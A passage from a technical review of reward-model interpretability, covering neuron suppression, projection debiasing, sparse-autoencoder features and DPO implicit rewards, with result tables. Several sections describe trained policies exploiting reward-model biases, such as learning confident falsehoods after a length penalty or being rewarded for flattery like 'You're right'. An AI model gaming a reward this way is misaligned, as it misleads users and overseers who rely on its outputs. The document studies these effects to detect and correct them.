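| RewardBench, longer answer preferred | 89.94 | 90.17 | 88.14 | 95.14 | 95.25 | 93.45 |
| RewardBench, shorter answer preferred | 89.34 | 89.42 | 90.99 | 77.93 | 78.02 | 85.12 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 86.68 | 86.18 | 84.00 | 88.43 | 88.95 | 82.39 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 45.68 | 47.59 | 51.25 | 49.82 | 49.04 | 59.55 |

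Setting aside the 500 tuning examples leaves roughly 2,500 pairs in RewardBench, so the overall gains from fixing neurons amount to about four pairs for GRM and three for FsfairX.

FsfairX is clearly biased towards longer answers. It is 17.2 points more accurate when the longer answer is the right one, and fixing the neurons leaves this gap unchanged, while the length penalty cuts it to 8.3. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method, unlike the penalty, does not lose accuracy on pairs where the stylish or longer answer is correct. For FsfairX this is unsurprising, because the method barely changes the model's preferences.

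The gains look larger in the policies. A reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for length.

| Policy and reward model | Adjusted: original | neurons fixed | length penalty | Raw: original | neurons fixed | length penalty |
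|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 50.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 60.5 | 54.6 |

Fixing the neurons raised the adjusted win rate in all four cases and the raw win rate in three. The length penalty had the best adjusted rate and the worst raw rate in all four. Which repair looks better therefore depends on whether the judge's preference for long answers counts as a bias.

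The penalty's poor raw results with GRM may be partly due to its coefficient, which the researchers took from earlier work by FsfairX's developers. With GRM, this coefficient made the penalty so strong that the shorter answer scored higher about three-quarters of the time. A penalty tuned to GRM might have done better.

The FsfairX rows are also puzzling because the policies improved by about 2 points even though fixing the neurons did not reduce the length bias in the labels. The preferred answer was the longer one in 63.2% of pairs before and 63.4% after. The improvement may come from some other change in the labels or from variation between training runs, which the study does not estimate.

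### Removing a bias at the last step

A developer can also remove a bias just before the reward output, without identifying any neurons. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built a vector p of length 1 for each attribute, much as Nadaf did for concepts, and deleted the component of the final vector that lies along p. For a linear reward output, this is the same as editing the reward direction:

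$$w_r \cdot \left(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\right) = \left(w_r - (w_r \cdot p)\,p\right) \cdot h$$

In tests on five reward models, this reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and an answer's position in a list. It did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or for a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two biases depend on context in ways that a single direction can't capture. If so, a small set of neurons probably can't capture them either.

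The direction of a bias also varies between models. On school mathematics questions, an older reward model favoured a correct answer more when it was padded to about 480 words. Several newer models penalised the padding, sometimes enough to prefer a shorter wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected, so a length penalty would make these models worse.

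### When one bias replaces another

Two biases can also offset each other, so successfully removing one can make the policy's answers worse. Suppose a reward model adds up points for quality, length and a confident tone. A careful, hedged answer gets 2 for quality, 2 for length and 0 for confidence, for a total of 4. A brief, confident falsehood gets 0, 0 and 3, for a total of 3. Removing the points for length leaves 2 for the careful answer and 3 for the falsehood, so the policy learns to produce the falsehood.

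Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this failure in *Reward Bias Substitution* and report an experiment that seems to show it. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the rewards of a recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens, and used four random seeds for each value of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
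|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

At λ = 8, the policy gave shorter answers, was wrong far more often on open questions, and stated slightly higher confidence. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the decline in accuracy.

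It is less clear that the policy began exploiting the reward model's bias toward confident answers. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, and the interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide (0.29 to 0.52). A strong penalty might reduce accuracy for other reasons, and this one also cut answer length well below the starting policy's. Measuring how much the reward model favors a confident tone in the final policies' answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

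The paper also proves that a benchmark of fixed answers can't detect the problem in general. The best policy under a reward r and the usual drift penalty β satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the answers it writes depend on the starting policy $\pi_{ref}$ as well as on the reward. In the proof, the benchmark, the reward model, the repair and even the true quality of every answer stay fixed while the starting policy varies. Depending on that policy, the same repair gives a clean improvement, an improvement alongside a new bias, a substitution, or a plain loss of quality. Telling these apart requires measuring quality and the other biases in the answers of policies trained before and after the repair.

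Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that reported all of this. They also retested two, the projection method that several of them had helped to develop and a statistical length correction. The length correction reduced the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it left the four newer reward models biased against length, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. The within-prompt result matters more because a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

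Neither retest covered neuron suppression, but Shinoda and colleagues measured all five stylistic features in some of their trained policies, which is part of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for. With GRM, the length penalty shortened Gemma's answers but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66, which may be a small case of substitution. Fixing the neurons left the average at 0.49. However, they did not track confidence or sycophancy, and a method that hardly reduces a bias is unlikely to shift it to another feature.

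### Do rare preferences have their own circuits?

In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) hypothesises that reward models develop separate circuits for rare kinds of preference, that these circuits get too little training, and that policies exploit the unreliable rewards they produce. It is a position paper and reports no experiments.

The proposed search begins with a difference in average activation between rare and common examples:

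$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{rare}\left[a_j\right] - \mathbb{E}_{common}\left[a_j\right]$$

Neurons with a large difference are candidates. The next steps are to group candidates that are active together into circuits and use activation patching to check that they affect the reward. A vulnerability score then ranks the circuits by how inconsistent they are on similar inputs, how much small disturbances change the reward, and how few of the rare examples activate them. Training would add examples that activate the most vulnerable circuits and penalise variation in those circuits' activations.

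The first step has the same weakness as the score Tanwar and Atanasova used. It doesn't compare chosen answers with rejected ones. If the rare examples were about tax law, $\Delta_j$ would find neurons that respond to tax law, whether or not they help judge answers about it. The patching step could catch this, provided it measures the margin instead of the reward.

The penalty on variation could do harm, because a circuit contributes to a preference by responding differently to good and bad answers. If training made its activation the same on every rare example, it would no longer contribute to the margin on any of them. Some of the proposed losses also need a target reward for each answer, which preference pairs don't provide.

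Existing results give the hypothesis mixed support. The memorised exceptions that Verhoeven and colleagues found fit the idea that unusual preferences are weakly learned, but the label-swapping experiment by Movva and colleagues suggests that a preference can be rare in the data and still have a strong effect. Neither result shows a separate circuit. Tanwar and Atanasova's results are slight evidence against one, since even two opposed objectives shared most of their top neurons, though the overlap score may exaggerate the sharing. Liu acknowledges that circuits may overlap.

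A researcher could test the idea by adding a known rare preference to the training data, such as always preferring metric units in recipes. Recipe pairs that differ only in their units would isolate the components behind that preference. If removing these components eliminated the preference but left the margins on ordinary recipe pairs unchanged, the preference would have something like its own circuit.

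## Features found with sparse autoencoders

Fixing a neuron that tracks length can also remove information about quality, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes as several features sharing the same neurons. Texts vary in far more ways than a layer has neurons, but most properties are absent from any one text, so a network can reuse its neurons without two uses clashing very often.

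Suppose a network represents three properties in a stream with only two entries, using the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The first entry rises when either of the first two properties is present, so that entry alone doesn't show which of the two is present, but the direction of the whole vector gives more information.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Shi and colleagues used a version called TopK, which consists of an encoder and a decoder:

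$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

Here x is an activation vector and z has one entry per feature. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features, which are the columns $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Shi and colleagues used 16,384 features with K = 64. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss instead of fixing K. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction.

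Neither loss measures whether people would recognise the features. Researchers hope that the directions the network itself uses are the easiest way to rebuild its activations from a few parts.

### A feature's contribution to the reward

If x is the final vector, the feature directions can be projected onto the reward direction just like the outputs of heads and MLPs. Writing e for the leftover $x - \hat{x}$, and again ignoring normalisation,

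$$r = \sum_i z_i \,(w_r \cdot d_i) + w_r \cdot b_{pre} + w_r \cdot e + b$$

A feature contributes its activation times $w_r \cdot d_i$. The two constants cancel in the margin, but the leftover usually doesn't.

Take the final vectors from the earlier two-layer example, (1.5, 1.1) for the chosen answer and (0.7, 1.0) for the rejected one, with $w_r = (2, -1)$. Suppose an autoencoder with $b_{pre} = 0$ has learned the three directions above and finds these activations:

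| Direction | $w_r \cdot d_i$ | Activation, chosen | Activation, rejected | Contribution, chosen | Contribution, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leftover | | | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The second feature is the most active in both answers but hardly affects the preference. The third raises the margin by lowering the rejected answer's reward. The features account for 1.3 of the 1.5 points, and the leftovers, (0.25, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), account for the other 0.2.

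A small reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. For example, if the reward weights are (2, −1), reconstruction errors of (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.1) are the same size, but the first doesn't affect the reward and the second changes it by 0.5 points. Sun and colleagues tested a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, using autoencoders trained on the original language model. Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the first ten layers, and more erratically in later layers. Part of that change may be common to both answers being compared, and would cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other.

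Nadaf proposed this decomposition and included it in his library, but had not run it. He wanted to know whether a few features have much larger values of $w_r \cdot d_i$ than the rest, and whether a small set explains most of the variation in reward on new answers. If so, a short list of features might describe most of what a reward model rewards. The answer would be clearest for the final vector, because at an earlier layer $w_r \cdot d_i$ has the same weakness as the Reward Lens.

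### Early work on a GPT-J preference model

One of the first attempts to find reward features examined an open preference model of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned from GPT-J on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each. On the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins, they used attribution patching to estimate each feature's effect on the reward, averaging the gradient over four steps. They then set the 300 most promising features to zero one at a time, measured the actual change in reward, and wrote short answers to check what the features responded to.

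Many of the reported features were superficial. One responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one chosen answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Several responded to parts of web addresses, such as the slashes after "https:". Others responded to repetition in an answer, or to the punctuation after it. Some features raised the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward, as did telling the user "You're right".

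Removing these features usually eliminated only part of the difference in reward. Removing two features together recovered most of the reward lost to repeated text. This had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and no effect on the comparison answers. For web addresses, even removing the top five features did not close the gap. Removing four features connected with thanks returned the reward to the plain answer's level in only some versions. All of these tests used a handful of prompts, mostly about simple facts.

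Readers of the study disagreed about why the features looked so shallow. One asked whether the autoencoder could express only simple features and so missed a more sensible computation, or whether preference learning really is this crude. The lead researcher blamed the model and its data, because GPT-J is limited, HH-RLHF is inconsistent, and the preference model separates chosen from rejected answers poorly. Another reader counted phrases in the training data and found patterns that could have taught the model these habits, along with many pairs that contradicted them. That reader suggested that the model might judge ordinary answers on better grounds and do badly only on unfamiliar text, such as the strange test answers. The lead researcher thought this explanation likely for the "Thank you" answers.

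Removing the features changed the reward, so they aren't merely an artefact of the method. But the study probably makes the model look shallower than it is. The researchers started with the pairs of answers whose rewards differed most, where the rejected answer may have an obvious fault, and concentrated on features that looked interesting. They report finding others that tracked relevance and grammar. The features also leave part of each difference in reward unexplained, and that part may come from a better computation that the autoencoders missed.

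A third reader asked whether using features was better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common and editing them. The reply was that features can reveal when an edit has changed something else that affects the reward, as when an edit meant to shorten an answer also deletes its final full stop. That would help in building minimal pairs, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

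### Features that separate safe from unsafe answers

Shi and colleagues searched for features by comparing the two sides of preference pairs. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs, and an autoencoder on activations three-quarters of the way through each network. For feature i, they added up the activations at the last token of every sentence, giving a total $h_i^+$ for the chosen answers and $h_i^-$ for the rejected ones. The feature's score was

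$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where C, the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features for their relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, using texts that activated them. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5.

Unlike Tanwar and Atanasova's average activations, the score compares chosen answers with rejected ones, but it doesn't correct for length. If rejected answers have three times as many sentences, a feature that is equally active in every sentence will look like a sign of unsafe text. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) faces a similar problem. The high-reward reasoning texts collected for it were also longer, so a feature that separates them from the low-reward ones might track length or whether the solution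 is complete.

Next, Shi and colleagues took the safe features' activation per token in each answer and subtracted that of the unsafe features. They scored each pair by subtracting the rejected answer's result from the chosen answer's. They then swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, or removed the lowest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

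| Change to the training pairs | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Swap 0.5%, chosen by features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by reward margin | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Swap 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
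| Remove 4%, chosen at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |

Swapping about 500 labels lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points and barely changed its chat score. The benefits of removing pairs are much less certain. Safety accuracy rose by 1.9 and 1.6 points, but removing random pairs moved the larger model's chat score by 3.6 points, so the safety gains could be noise.

Some of the "noisy" pairs may also be correctly labelled. In one pair with a negative score, the prompt asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", and the chosen answer gives writing advice while the rejected one refuses. A reward model needs pairs like this to learn when refusing is wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that removing too many pairs discards informative borderline cases.

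The experiment shows that the features are good for finding influential pairs, but not that the reward model uses those features to compute its score. The new reward models were trained on the altered labels, so any method that found the same pairs would have had the same effect. Movva and colleagues also changed a reward model's safety accuracy by swapping labels, but their features came from a text-embedding model that played no part in computing the reward.

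In an appendix, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of feature 3389, which they associate with refusing harmful requests, by five. The chosen answer's reward rose by an average of 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. In one safety pair they describe separately, it rose from 4.72 to 5.94 while the rejected answer's reward stayed the same. This is causal evidence, but only for a single feature. The chat result adds little, because multiplying an activation of zero doesn't change it.

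### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside the reward model, which they call SARM. They trained it on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, then discarded the decoder and every later layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs:

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Preference training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the layers below the encoder, while the encoder stays fixed. With no reconstruction there is no leftover, so the contributions add up to the reward exactly. In the largest version, the settings imply about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. (A related method, *SparseRM* (2025), matters more for replacing a missing reward model, which the next section covers.)

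The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 66.5% for ArmoRM. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. About 1.3 points of the 1.8-point lead over Skywork come from one of the six categories, "ties", and SARM scored lower than Skywork on safety and factuality. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5% and 64.2%. It would be fairer to compare SARM with an ordinary reward output trained on the same half of the same network.

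High accuracy is also weak evidence that the features are meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the 4-billion-parameter version still scored 68.4%, presumably because the layers below adapted to it during training. Such adaptation could also change what a feature responds to in SARM itself. Zhang and colleagues labelled the features after preference training, so the labels at least describe the features in their final form.

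Accuracy depended heavily on the depth of the encoder. In the version based on a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 36.2% with the encoder at layer 7, 53.6% at layer 10, 62.5% at layer 14 and 62.9% at layer 28. A network can evidently learn to produce most of its preference by the middle layer, which supports the earlier doubt about what Skywork's late crystallisation means.

To test whether SARM is adjustable, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most strongly associated with chosen answers on safety prompts and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the chosen answers to RewardBench 2's safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution for everything else hardly moved. Given the formula, the rise was guaranteed wherever a feature with a positive weight was active. Multiplying its weight by c changes each reward by

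$$\Delta r = (c - 1)\, w_i z_i$$

The experiment shows where the feature is active, but not whether the change improves safety judgements. That depends on how active the feature is in the rejected answers to the same prompts, which Zhang and colleagues grouped with all the answers to other prompts. Any activity in those rejected answers could be hard to see in the combined distribution. Measuring the change in the margin between chosen and rejected answers would have been a better test.

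### Does a readable label describe what a feature does?

All of these studies rely to some extent on labels that people or language models wrote after reading texts on which a feature was active. Such a label describes what activates the feature, which is a different matter from how the feature affects the reward. The studies differ in how well they tested the second part:

| Study | Direct intervention on features |
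|---|---|
| GPT-J preference model | Set features to zero and measured the reward |
| Nadaf | None; proposed the decomposition |
| Shi and colleagues | Amplified one feature on 40 pairs; otherwise labelled features and edited training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rescaled one feature's weight; otherwise labelled features |
| Sun and colleagues | Set ten features to zero in each of six reward models |

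Labels can be wrong even about what activates a feature. Shi and colleagues list feature 11702 among the unsafe features under the heading "harmful or unsafe content". But according to GPT-4o's explanation, the feature responds to text about avoiding harm and promoting respect, and the examples suggest it is more active in refusals. If it was one of the 32 selected features, refusals lowered an answer's safety score. Its total activation may have been higher on the rejected answers because they were longer, or because the data penalises unnecessary refusals.

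Zhang and colleagues label one feature "ethical considerations", but its examples include an ordinary invitation to ask more questions. They also list the same sentence about reusable code under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". In SARM, each feature's effect on the reward is known exactly, but what the feature means remains doubtful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an autoencoder doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

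Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 500 random features with human ratings. More than 80% of the scores matched, and none differed by more than two points. But both sets of ratings were based on the same activating texts, so their agreement is not evidence about the reward.

Sun and colleagues carried out the most thorough intervention, aimed at removing the preference for formatted text. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain version containing the same words. They then chose ten features, all from the first ten layers, that were consistently more active in the formatted version. Whenever a reward model scored an answer, they encoded the model's activations, set those ten features to zero, and passed on the decoder's output.

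Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the better style, and fell by 5.1 on the easy pairs. It fell by 1.0 when both answers had the same style. Weakening a preference for formatting should produce this pattern, so the features seem to have had roughly the expected role. The gap between easy and hard pairs narrowed from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the stylistic bias remained.

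Some of the change may not come from removing the ten features, because the method also discards the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct at every edited layer. Running the model on reconstructed activations with no features removed would measure this side effect. Alternatively, a researcher could subtract only each feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the original activation. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also adjusts a frozen reward model through autoencoder features, to reduce changes in preference when an answer is reworded.

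GPT-4o-mini gave a misleading label to feature 10175, one of the formatting features. It described the feature as responding to sections that highlight key features of items or concepts, but in the examples the feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold text, whether that text names a person or a new heating system. Anyone who trusted the label might have kept the feature as a sign of well-organised content.

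Reward models can use the same feature differently, so even an accurate label doesn't show how much a feature matters. Removing the features selected on Skywork lowered Skywork's own accuracy on easy pairs by 5 points. In a reward model from the Tulu 3 family, which shares the Llama-3.1-8B architecture, removing the same features lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2%. Its accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, so it went from strongly favouring the better-formatted answer to slightly favouring the plainer one.

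## Scores that replace a missing reward model

Nearly all the circuit searches described so far needed the weights of a reward model, which researchers often can't get because laboratories keep the reward models from their own training pipelines private. Nadaf points out that methods that work on weights can't analyse a reward model available only through an API. Open reward models from large developers were rare when Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) wrote, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, that no major laboratory had openly released one, although Nvidia had published Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in 2024. Sometimes there is no reward model to release, because methods such as DPO train the policy directly on preference pairs.

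When the reward model is missing, a researcher can still run the same search by replacing the reward margin with the margin of a substitute score. "Fallback proxy mode" is a descriptive label for this. The resulting circuit explains the substitute score. Claiming that it also explains the missing reward model's preference requires separate evidence.

### Another open reward model

The simplest substitute is a reward model r′ that someone else has trained and released:

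$$\text{margin} = r'(x, y_{chosen}) - r'(x, y_{rejected})$$

All the earlier methods apply directly to r′, the score from the other reward model, but the circuit they find is in that reward model. This seriously limits their use for understanding a policy. Patching the policy's activations can't change r′ for a fixed answer, because r′ depends only on the answer's text. The researcher would have to let the policy write new answers after each intervention and score those, which takes far more compute and adds random variation.

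The choice of reward model also matters. Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models, including the two that Nadaf examined, on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer (about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma). The models' rankings all correlated positively, but some much more strongly than others.

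Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest and lowest rewards to very different tokens. The one built on Gemma 2 gave high rewards to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" above "love", and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse". A circuit for low rewards might therefore detect offensive language in one model and code fragments in the other.

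One-word answers are unlike the answers in preference data, so this test probably exaggerates how much the models disagree on ordinary pairs. The models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard and the language models they were built on together explained about 80% of the variation in how similarly they ranked the answers. Christian and colleagues infer that reward models inherit quirks from their base models. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten models, but a substitute with the same base as the missing reward model seems the safer choice.

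### The implicit reward

The probabilities of a policy trained with DPO imply a reward. Recall that under a reward r and drift penalty β, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x) \right] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the margin. What remains is the implicit reward:

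$$r_{imp}(x,y) = \beta \left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x) \right]$$

DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for preference pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left( r_{imp}(x, y_{chosen}) - r_{imp}(x, y_{rejected}) \right)$$

To compute the implicit reward, a researcher needs the policy and the reference model, which is normally the policy as it was just before preference training. The value of β only sets the scale of the reward.

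In an invented example, the chosen answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 10. The chosen answer's log-probability is −60 under the policy and −66 under the reference model, and the rejected answer's is −20 and −21. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the margin is +0.5. Training made both answers more likely, but it raised the chosen answer's log-probability by more.

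The implicit reward measures what preference training changed, so any preference the reference model already had cancels out. If the reference model already refused harmful requests and training didn't change this, the implicit reward would be no higher for refusing than for complying.

### When the implicit reward departs from the real one

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every answer independently, but in a real network these probabilities all depend on the same weights. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the implicit reward, among those the policy can express, whose predicted choices are closest to those of the true reward. This measure of closeness weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data.

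Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The implicit margins of answer 1 over answer 3 and of answer 3 over answer 2 are both βθ. Answer 3 must therefore rank between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest.

Suppose nearly all the training pairs compare answers 1 and 3, whose true margin is 1. DPO then sets βθ to about 1, which gives answer 1 an implicit margin of 2 over answer 2, even though answer 1 has the lower true reward. With β = 10, the policy's average true reward also falls from 2 to about 1.97. More data would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited preferences generated from the true reward.

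We can't infer from this example how often DPO reverses preferences in practice, because a language model has billions of parameters and the analysis covers only policies that stay close to the reference model. But the example shows that two policies trained on the same underlying preferences can have different implicit rewards only because their datasets contained different mixes of comparisons. Circuits found in the two policies could differ for the same reason.

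Another complication is that DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which can grow while both answers become less likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* and show it in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. "Likelihood displacement" is the fall in the chosen answer's probability. Suppose training had lowered the chosen answer's log-probability in the invented pair from −66 to −70 and the rejected answer's from −21 to −30. The implicit rewards would be −0.4 and −0.9, and the margin would again be +0.5.

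Chen and colleagues trace displacement to the overlap between the two answers' gradients. Let $s_c$ and $s_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A DPO update moves the weights along $s_c - s_r$, so to a first approximation the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\lVert s_c \rVert^2 - s_c \cdot s_r$$

If $s_c = (1, 0)$ and $s_r = (2, 1)$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1, and the rejected answer's in proportion to 2 − 5 = −3. The margin therefore grows even though both log-probabilities fall. The gradients $s_c$ and $s_r$ usually point in similar directions, since both answers are fluent replies to the same prompt.

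When displacement is strong, much of the implicit margin comes from making the rejected answer unlikely. Noising alone may then miss important components, because it measures only the chosen answer's score. A head that lowers the probability of particular words in the rejected answer may not affect the score of a chosen answer that doesn't contain them. Denoising, which measures the rejected answer's score, is more likely to find it.

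### How well the implicit reward predicts preferences

Researchers have mostly tested the implicit reward by checking how often it ranks unseen pairs correctly. In an early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on the same pairs, once as reward models and once with DPO. The two did about equally well on new pairs from the training dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in over 90% of runs, though the average gap was only 3 points and the largest was 7.

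*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports larger gaps, and not always in the same direction. The researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters both ways, with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
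| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same test set, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

According to the study, the implicit reward relies more on an answer's exact wording than reward models do. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Reward models and the implicit reward both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had given it the opposite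 preference for the paraphrases.

This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Making one word of agreement more likely makes other words that could take its place less likely, including its synonyms. A reward model has no such constraint, and its reward depends on the final vector, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

The study also tested whether the implicit reward does worse because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training, the implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the policy never wrote a correct one. Recognising good answers evidently doesn't depend on being able to write them, so a circuit for the implicit reward need not be one the policy uses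 to write them.

Neither study looked at internal components, but the results suggest that implicit-reward circuits will contain more components tied to particular words than a reward model's circuit. Repeating the search on paraphrased pairs should reveal these components. The results conflict in places. Lin and colleagues found no gap on new pairs from the training dataset, while the later study found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. The later study also found that the implicit reward was better on mathematics and code after training on chat. A published accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well the implicit reward will work on a new set of pairs.

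### Log-probabilities without a reference model

If the reference model is missing too, the policy's own log-probabilities are still available. The raw margin is

$$\log \pi(y_{chosen} \mid x) - \log \pi(y_{rejected} \mid x)$$

For the invented pair, this is −60 − (−20) = −40. The policy seems to prefer the rejected answer strongly, but most of the difference comes from the chosen answer's 30 extra tokens. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens |y| removes this direct effect of length:

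$$\frac{\log \pi(y_{chosen} \mid x)}{|y_{chosen}|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_{rejected} \mid x)}{|y_{rejected}|}$$

The margin is now −1.5 − (−2.0) = +0.5. It equals the implicit margin only by coincidence, because the two have different units. Some training methods use such log-probabilities directly. SimPO, for example, trains on per-token log-probabilities without a reference model.

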